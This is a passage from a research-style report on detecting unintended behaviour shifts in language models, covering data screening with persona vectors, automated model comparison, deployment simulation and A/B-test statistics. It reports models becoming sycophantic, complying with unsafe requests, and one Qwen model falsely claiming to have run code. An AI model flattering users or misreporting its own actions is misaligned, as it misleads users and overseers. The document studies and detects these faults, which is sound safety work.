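Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used the same tool to predict how training would change a model. For each pair of answers in Dolci, a public collection used to train open models, they measured which features were stronger in the chosen answer than in the rejected one. They then grouped features that tend to occur together and looked for kinds of prompt where the difference was unusually large. After training Llama 3.1 8B on the data, they compared their predictions with the actual changes. Predictions for the whole dataset explained 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed, while predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. Many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to have a clear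 effect.

The search found examples that taught the model to comply with unsafe requests, and the trained model did worse on safety tests. It also found a small set of physics prompts in which the chosen answers went along with users' speculative theories. Training made the model more sycophantic about physics, but its scores on general sycophancy tests, already high, hardly changed. A developer who ran only the general tests would have missed the shift. Of several remedies tried, even the best reduced the physics sycophancy by an amount that could have been due to chance.

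Reward models also need to be checked. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces their excessive preference for flattery, padding and vague claims to their training data. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search that rediscovered the known length and formatting biases without hints. Another search, in *RewardExplainer* (2026), found six biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration and polished language. Further training on examples that targeted these biases made three reward models more resistant to them.

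However, suppressing one bias can redirect training toward others. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), this happens when several superficial features go along with quality. The paper also cites two methods of removing the length bias, both of which more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted a long answer. Developers should therefore repeat the whole search after each correction, not just the test for the corrected bias.

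### Screening examples with persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They averaged the model's activity over answers that show the trait and over answers that don't, then subtracted one average from the other. The resulting vector may track something else, such as excitement, so it needs to be tested. Yang and colleagues checked that adding a similar vector made a model more sycophantic and subtracting it made the model less so before they used it to score training data.

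Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for scoring a training example:

score = v · [a(x, training answer) − a(x, model's own answer)]

Here v is the vector, a is the model's internal activity for prompt x and an answer, and the dot product measures how far the difference points in the trait's direction. The formula subtracts the activity for the model's own answer because a model learns from an example only what it would not already have written. If a flattering training answer scores 2.0 and the model's own answer scores 1.9, the example adds 0.1. If a milder training answer scores 1.0 and the model's own answer scores 0.2, the example adds 0.8 and pushes the model eight times as far.

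Kowal and colleagues tested the method on two small models and four datasets, in which half of the examples contained bad medical advice, insecure code, wrong mathematics or abnormal opinions. Removing the highest-scoring examples before training generally weakened the unwanted trait. The scores were less reliable when the faulty examples looked nothing like the trait, as when wrong mathematics made a model more "evil". A faster version of the method, which leaves out the model's own answer, sometimes failed completely in such cases.

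The same faster version did best on a real set of conversations written by volunteers. Training on the whole set raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector ranked safest produced the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8.

The main advantage is speed. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions, an older method that estimates how each example would change the model's weights. At those rates, a million examples would take about 39 hours instead of 13 days.

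### When every example looks harmless

Screening of this kind assumes that some examples are worse than others. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where that assumption fails. The researchers asked models 1,000 factual questions that the models answered correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 ways, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". In OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the share of answers that changed from right to wrong rose from 12% to 32% during preference training.

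Of the 260,000 pairs of answers in the training data, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed a model giving in when it was right. Filtering out as many as 60,000 suspicious pairs made little difference.

The cause was the choice of models used to write the answers. In much of the data, a large Qwen model wrote every chosen answer and a very small one wrote every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to a challenge, so training on the difference between them taught this habit along with the better writing. When the researchers swapped the labels, making the small model's answers the chosen ones, the trained model gave in only 0.6% of the time, compared with 35% under the original labels.

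A dataset can favor a trait on average even when no single example makes this visible. Suppose that in a hypothetical dataset of 125,000 pairs, each chosen answer scores on average 0.01 higher on a sycophancy vector than its rejected partner, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.5. Nobody could pick out the harmful pairs, but the average difference would have a standard error of about 0.0014, putting it about seven standard errors above zero. A team should therefore check the dataset's average score difference as well as its highest-scoring examples.

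Testing the models that write the examples is even simpler. In 15 training runs with different pairs of these models, the logarithm of the ratio between the pair's sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a remedy that doesn't depend on finding bad examples. In that study, filtering also failed, but penalising the model during training for relying on its internal sycophancy direction stopped the increase in sycophancy and kept the other benefits of the preference data.

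A language model can also read the training data and forecast how fine-tuning on it will change a model's behaviour. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this with over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a dataset would noticeably increase a fault such as sycophancy or deception. Frontier models that answered directly did about as well as chance. A better system had GPT-5 inspect the data and rate how coherently and how broadly it pushed toward misbehaviour, then combined those ratings with how often each fault had appeared before. This system was right 69.7% of the time on a test set split evenly between increases and non-increases.

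The forecasts are useful but produce many false alarms. Only about 22% of the real test cases showed an increase. If the system is equally accurate on cases with and without an increase, about four in ten of its warnings would be correct. Removing the flagged examples from real training data usually improved scores on the multiple-choice questions used to measure faults, but had no clear benefit in open conversation. The forecasts also cover only supervised fine-tuning, so they would not have applied to a new reward signal like the one in the GPT-4o update.

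### Comparing the old and new versions

Once a candidate model exists, a developer can compare it with the current one without deciding in advance what to look for. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe an automatic way to do this:

1. Sort a large set of prompts into groups by subject, and have both models answer every prompt under the same settings.
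2. For each group, show a language model about 20 pairs of answers and ask it for one hypothesis about how the two models differ.
3. Give a second language model the hypothesis and a new answer from the same group, without revealing who wrote it. The judge scores from 0 to 100 which of the two described models the answer resembles.
4. Test whether the scores separate the two models' answers better than chance would.
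5. Correct for the number of hypotheses, then summarise those that pass.

The fourth step uses the Mann–Whitney U test, which pairs every answer from one model with every answer from the other and counts the pairs that the judge's scores put in the right order. Dividing that count by the total number of pairs gives the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

The correction matters because a team that tests 135 hypotheses at the 5% level would expect about seven to pass even if the models were identical. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at rank k, that satisfies

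p ≤ 0.05 × k / 135

It accepts that hypothesis and all those ranked above it, which keeps the expected share of false findings among accepted hypotheses at or below 5%. If 41 hypotheses pass, the largest accepted p-value is at most 0.015.

Pope and colleagues tested the method by giving one copy of a Gemini model a persona through its prompt and leaving the other copy unchanged. They tried 36 personas, four times each, and looked only at prompt groups about subjects other than the persona. In every run, at least one hypothesis described the persona correctly, and on average 65% of the groups produced a correct hypothesis. The average AUC was 0.94 within a group and 0.88 on the other groups. These rates are likely to be the method's best case, because a persona spelled out in a prompt is probably easier to detect than the side effect of a slightly different reward.

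The table shows how many hypotheses passed, on average, for three real changes to small models.

| Change to the model | Statements about personality and values | Prompts about people and groups | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 of 135 | 25 of 50 | 13 of 15 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 of 135 | 37 of 50 | 13 of 15 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 of 135 | 10 of 50 | 1 of 15 |

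The second row is the most useful for a developer. After one of the ten edits, which concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, the model began to describe entertainers as political figures connected with Albania or the Soviet Union. A conventional personality test, which compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no", showed almost no change. The last row shows that the result can depend on the choice of prompts. Prompts about personality revealed nothing, while prompts about people and groups revealed vaguer and less accurate answers.

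Writing and testing a hypothesis cost about nine cents, so the 200 hypotheses in one row of the table would cost roughly $18, plus the cost of generating the answers. The method is weakest at detecting rare behaviour. In the earlier invented example, 8% of Nerdy answers mentioned goblins. If a new model mentioned goblins at that rate, the old one never did, and their answers were otherwise alike, the AUC would be at most 0.54. The weakest differences that passed in these tests averaged between 0.57 and 0.62. Counting every word in both models' answers would find the goblin difference far more cheaply. The method also scores each answer separately, so it can't detect a change that develops over a conversation.

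### Which traits move together

A developer who knows which trait it wants to change still has to choose which other traits to test. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering a model toward one behaviour affected others, using 67 behaviours and three open models. A separate model scored the steered models' answers on all 67. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours tested showed a significant side effect.

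A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. When behaviours such as taking the initiative and explaining in depth became more common, concise answers became less common, and vice versa. A developer that wants shorter answers should therefore test whether the explanations are still adequate, as Anthropic found after limiting Claude Code's word count.

Steering a model toward one behaviour often affects a second behaviour differently from how steering toward the second affects the first. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The similarity between two steering directions can't predict this asymmetry, because it is the same whichever behaviour comes first.

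Ong and colleagues instead estimated how a push toward behaviour i would spread through the model's later layers, and how strongly the result would register as behaviour j:

predicted effect of i on j = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

Here vᵢ is the steering direction, W is a map of how activity changes between layers, and rⱼ is a detector for the second behaviour. The researchers learned W and the detectors from ordinary, unsteered answers. Among the 10% of side effects it predicted would be largest, the forecast got the direction of change right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting size, which depended mostly on how easily the second behaviour changes in general.

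These results concern steering, and nobody has shown that the same map predicts the effects of training on a new reward. For now, the forecasts are most useful for choosing which tests to run first.

### Known traits, broken down by subject

When a developer already worries about a trait, a dedicated test is more sensitive than a general search, provided the results are broken down. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes the full study behind the company's figures for Claude. The study drew on about 38,000 requests for guidance in a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026.

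The overall sycophancy rate was 9%, but it was much higher in conversations about spirituality (38%) and relationships (25%). Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations and accounted for about a third of all the sycophantic ones. Anthropic therefore chose to work on relationships first, although the rate for spirituality was higher.

Anthropic found that people pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback, twice the rate in conversations without it. Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial relationship problems for training.

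Before release, Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback button. Anthropic gave the new model the first part of each conversation and presented the earlier replies as the model's own. Models tend to stay consistent with their previous replies, so this makes it harder for them to avoid sycophancy. Opus 4.7's halved sycophancy rate on relationships comes from this test.

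A test set built from past failures is biased, because some failures are partly luck and even an unchanged model would avoid some of them on a second attempt. Testers therefore need to rerun the old model alongside the new one. Anthropic cautions that many things changed between the two models, so the improvement can't be credited to the new training data alone. The classifier was itself a Claude model, and staff checked only a small part of its judgements by hand.

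### Replaying real prompts and simulating long conversations

OpenAI now uses a related method on a broader sample. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the process. The researchers take conversations that people had with an earlier model and remove identifying details. They then replace the old model's last answer with a new one from the candidate model, and look for both known and unfamiliar faults. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* explains that the company can take the same measurements after release to check its forecasts.

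The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* reports that in tests with GPT-5 models, OpenAI's method predicted the direction of error trends correctly 92% of the time. According to *Predicting LLM safety before release*, a summary on the Alignment Forum, OpenAI checked its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on faults whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A rise in sycophancy from 9% to 12% would fall below that threshold, so the method's record on larger changes is weak evidence of whether it would detect such a rise.

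Replayed prompts resemble what users write more closely than fixed test questions do, and they make a model less likely to recognise that it is in a test. But the candidate writes only one answer, to a conversation that an older model shaped, so a replay can't show whether a more flattering model would have made the conversation worse over ten turns. Outside researchers can rarely use replay because, as OpenAI notes, companies usually can't share private conversations with them.

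Simulated conversations can reveal some trait shifts before release. One model plays a user with a particular problem and temperament, the candidate model replies for 20 or 50 turns, and a judge reads the whole exchange. The candidate's replies can influence what the simulated user does next. However, the simulated user may not behave like a real person in distress, and the team still has to think of the right kind of person to simulate.

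Some behaviour appears only after several turns. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) cite Gemma 3 27B, which expresses apparent emotional distress late in a conversation. Their method can detect such a tendency without reproducing the conversation. They train a small, random part of a model's weights on blatant examples of a behaviour and measure how readily the model learns it, because a model that already has the tendency needs less training.

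Kane and colleagues tested their method on a Qwen model that sometimes falsely claims to have run code. For this behaviour, training 5% of the adjustable weights produced 64% of the effect of training them all. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the model was not known to do, it produced none of that effect. The method also distinguished sycophantic test models from honest ones when ten prompting techniques could not. An auditor still has to specify the behaviour first, and the researchers have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

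### Making expert testing count

Hands-on testing is the most flexible check and the easiest to dismiss. OpenAI gives this work to experienced model designers who know its behaviour rules well, yet it dismissed their judgement before the GPT-4o update. A blind comparison would make their judgement easier to weigh against an A/B test. For example, 20 testers could each talk with the old and new versions without knowing which is which, then say which one flatters more. If the versions were equally flattering, 16 or more testers would pick the new one only about 0.6% of the time. Such a result would be as statistically strong as many A/B results, and the comparison would take a day of staff time. It would only measure what testers were asked about, so they should also describe any other differences they notice before they learn which version was which.

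### Guardrails and rare harms in A/B tests

OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests before the GPT-4o update "didn't have the right signals" to reveal sycophancy. A team could add a guardrail metric for this, for example by running a sycophancy classifier like Anthropic's on conversations from both test groups and not launching if sycophancy rises too much.

A release rule that blocks only statistically significant increases in a trait can let a harmful update through because the test had too little data. Suppose sycophancy is 9% with the old version and 10% with the new one, in 1,000 conversations each. The difference is not statistically significant, so the rule would allow the update. But the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.6 percentage points to a rise of 3.6. If the team had decided beforehand that a rise of two points was unacceptable, it could not yet rule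 one out. A stricter rule avoids this by requiring the whole interval to stay below the limit.

Rare harms need far larger tests. The usual formula for the number of users in each group, at 5% significance (two-sided) and 80% power, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates with the old and new versions. To detect a rise from 0.07%, OpenAI's estimate for users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, to 0.10%, a test needs about 148,000 users per group.

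| What the test measures | Old rate | New rate | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with a rare harm | 0.07% | 0.14% | 34,000 users |
| Users with a rare harm | 0.07% | 0.10% | 148,000 users |
| Users with a rare harm | 0.07% | 0.077% | 2.35 million users |
| Sycophantic guidance conversations | 9% | 12% | 1,600 conversations |

If the share of users showing such signs rose from 0.07% to 0.1%, a team comparing two groups of 148,000 users would expect 104 affected people in one and 148 in the other. With 10,000 users in each group, it would expect seven and ten, and would detect the increase only about one time in nine. Yet among 800 million weekly users, the same increase would mean 240,000 more people showing these signs.

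If the classifier also wrongly flags one healthy user in a thousand, the measured rates become about 0.17% and 0.20%, and the test needs about 320,000 users per group, more than twice as many. The last row of the table suggests that measuring the trait that might cause the harm is more practical. The trait is common enough for a small test, so a team doesn't have to wait until enough people have been hurt. This works only if the trait is linked to the harm, which needs separate research.

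Longer tests can catch effects that grow or fade over time, such as the attachment that Kirk and colleagues measured. A company can release an update while keeping a small, random group of users on the old version for several months. Everyone else gets the update without delay, but the company finds problems only after most users have the new model.

Developers can survey people some time after they use the chatbot to find out whether they followed its advice and how things turned out. The survey should include people who have stopped using the product, since they may have left because of bad advice. It can still miss harm, because a user who ended a friendship on the chatbot's advice may remain satisfied with that advice, and the friend isn't surveyed.

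Results by user group matter because, as the simulated-approval experiments showed, training can lead a model to single out a susceptible 2% of users while the average improves. Useful groups include people with memory switched on, heavy users and people who ask about relationships. Splitting the results reduces statistical power. If a group makes up 2% of users and each user contributes one conversation, detecting a rise from 9% to 12% in that group takes about 80,000 users per version. A team that examines 50 groups at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms, so it needs a correction like the one Pope and colleagues use.

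### Warning patterns in the cases

Most of the cases in earlier sections involved a sign that somebody could have checked, although not always before the public saw the product.

| Warning pattern | Case | Was the sign available before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| A metric rises while experts object | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes, from hands-on testing |
| A new reward has no test for its likely side effect | Thumbs-up reward in the same update | Yes, the launch tests did not include sycophancy |
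| A fault would raise the same metric as an improvement | More queries at Bing after a bug | Yes, anyone could look at the search results during the test |
| A score ignores the content it rewards | Facebook's points for comments | Partly. The formula was known, but the click data came months later |
| A trait is concentrated in one setting | Goblins in the Nerdy personality | Probably, but nobody was counting the words |
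| A reward model prefers the new version on familiar prompts only | Version 12 of Meta's AI characters | Yes, both comparisons could run offline |
| A high rank depends partly on style | Experimental Llama 4 Maverick | Yes, style control had existed since 2024 |
| A wider set of tests gives a worse result | Word limit in Claude Code | Yes, but Anthropic ran the wider set only afterwards |
| An unrelated safety count rises | New o4-mini, June 2025 | Unclear. Monitoring found it after release |

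Some of these warning signs would have been hard to spot before release. Counting a model's mentions of goblins is easy, but only someone who already suspected a problem with them would think to do it. Finding the Bing and Facebook signs required no new technique, only someone willing to ask what else could have raised the metric.

The table also leaves out launches that went well. Testers probably object to many updates that turn out fine, and companies rarely publish those cases. Without them, nobody can say how often a given pattern leads to problems, so a pattern is a better reason to investigate an update than to cancel its launch.

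### False alarms, cost and who can block a launch

More checks mean more false alarms. Suppose a company considers 100 updates, of which ten have a serious unintended shift, and runs ten independent checks on each. If every check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 36 of the 90 good updates will fail at least one. Even if the checks catch nine of the ten bad updates, only one flagged update in five will have a serious shift, and staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

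Repeating a failed check on fresh prompts removes most of these false alarms. Of the 36 good updates that failed the first time, only about two would fail again, while most of the bad ones would. The second round takes relatively little testing because it covers fewer than half of the updates. Repeating the check doesn't help when the check is biased, for example if a judge treats every friendly answer as flattery.

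Large companies can usually afford these checks. Reading a rubric takes minutes, Pope and colleagues' comparison costs tens of dollars, and a blind test by staff takes a day. Large A/B tests and delayed surveys mostly take time, during which a rival may release something better. They also expose thousands of people to a version that may be harmful, which is a reason to run the offline checks first.

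Someone must also be able to act on a check's results. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. It has since promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch, but it didn't say in its post-mortem who would decide. At Facebook, the integrity team could propose corrections, but Zuckerberg decided whether to launch them.

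Two rules would make such a veto harder to dismiss. The company could write down its limits before it sees the results, so nobody can adjust them to fit a popular candidate. It could also give the decision to someone whose targets don't depend on the metric that improved.
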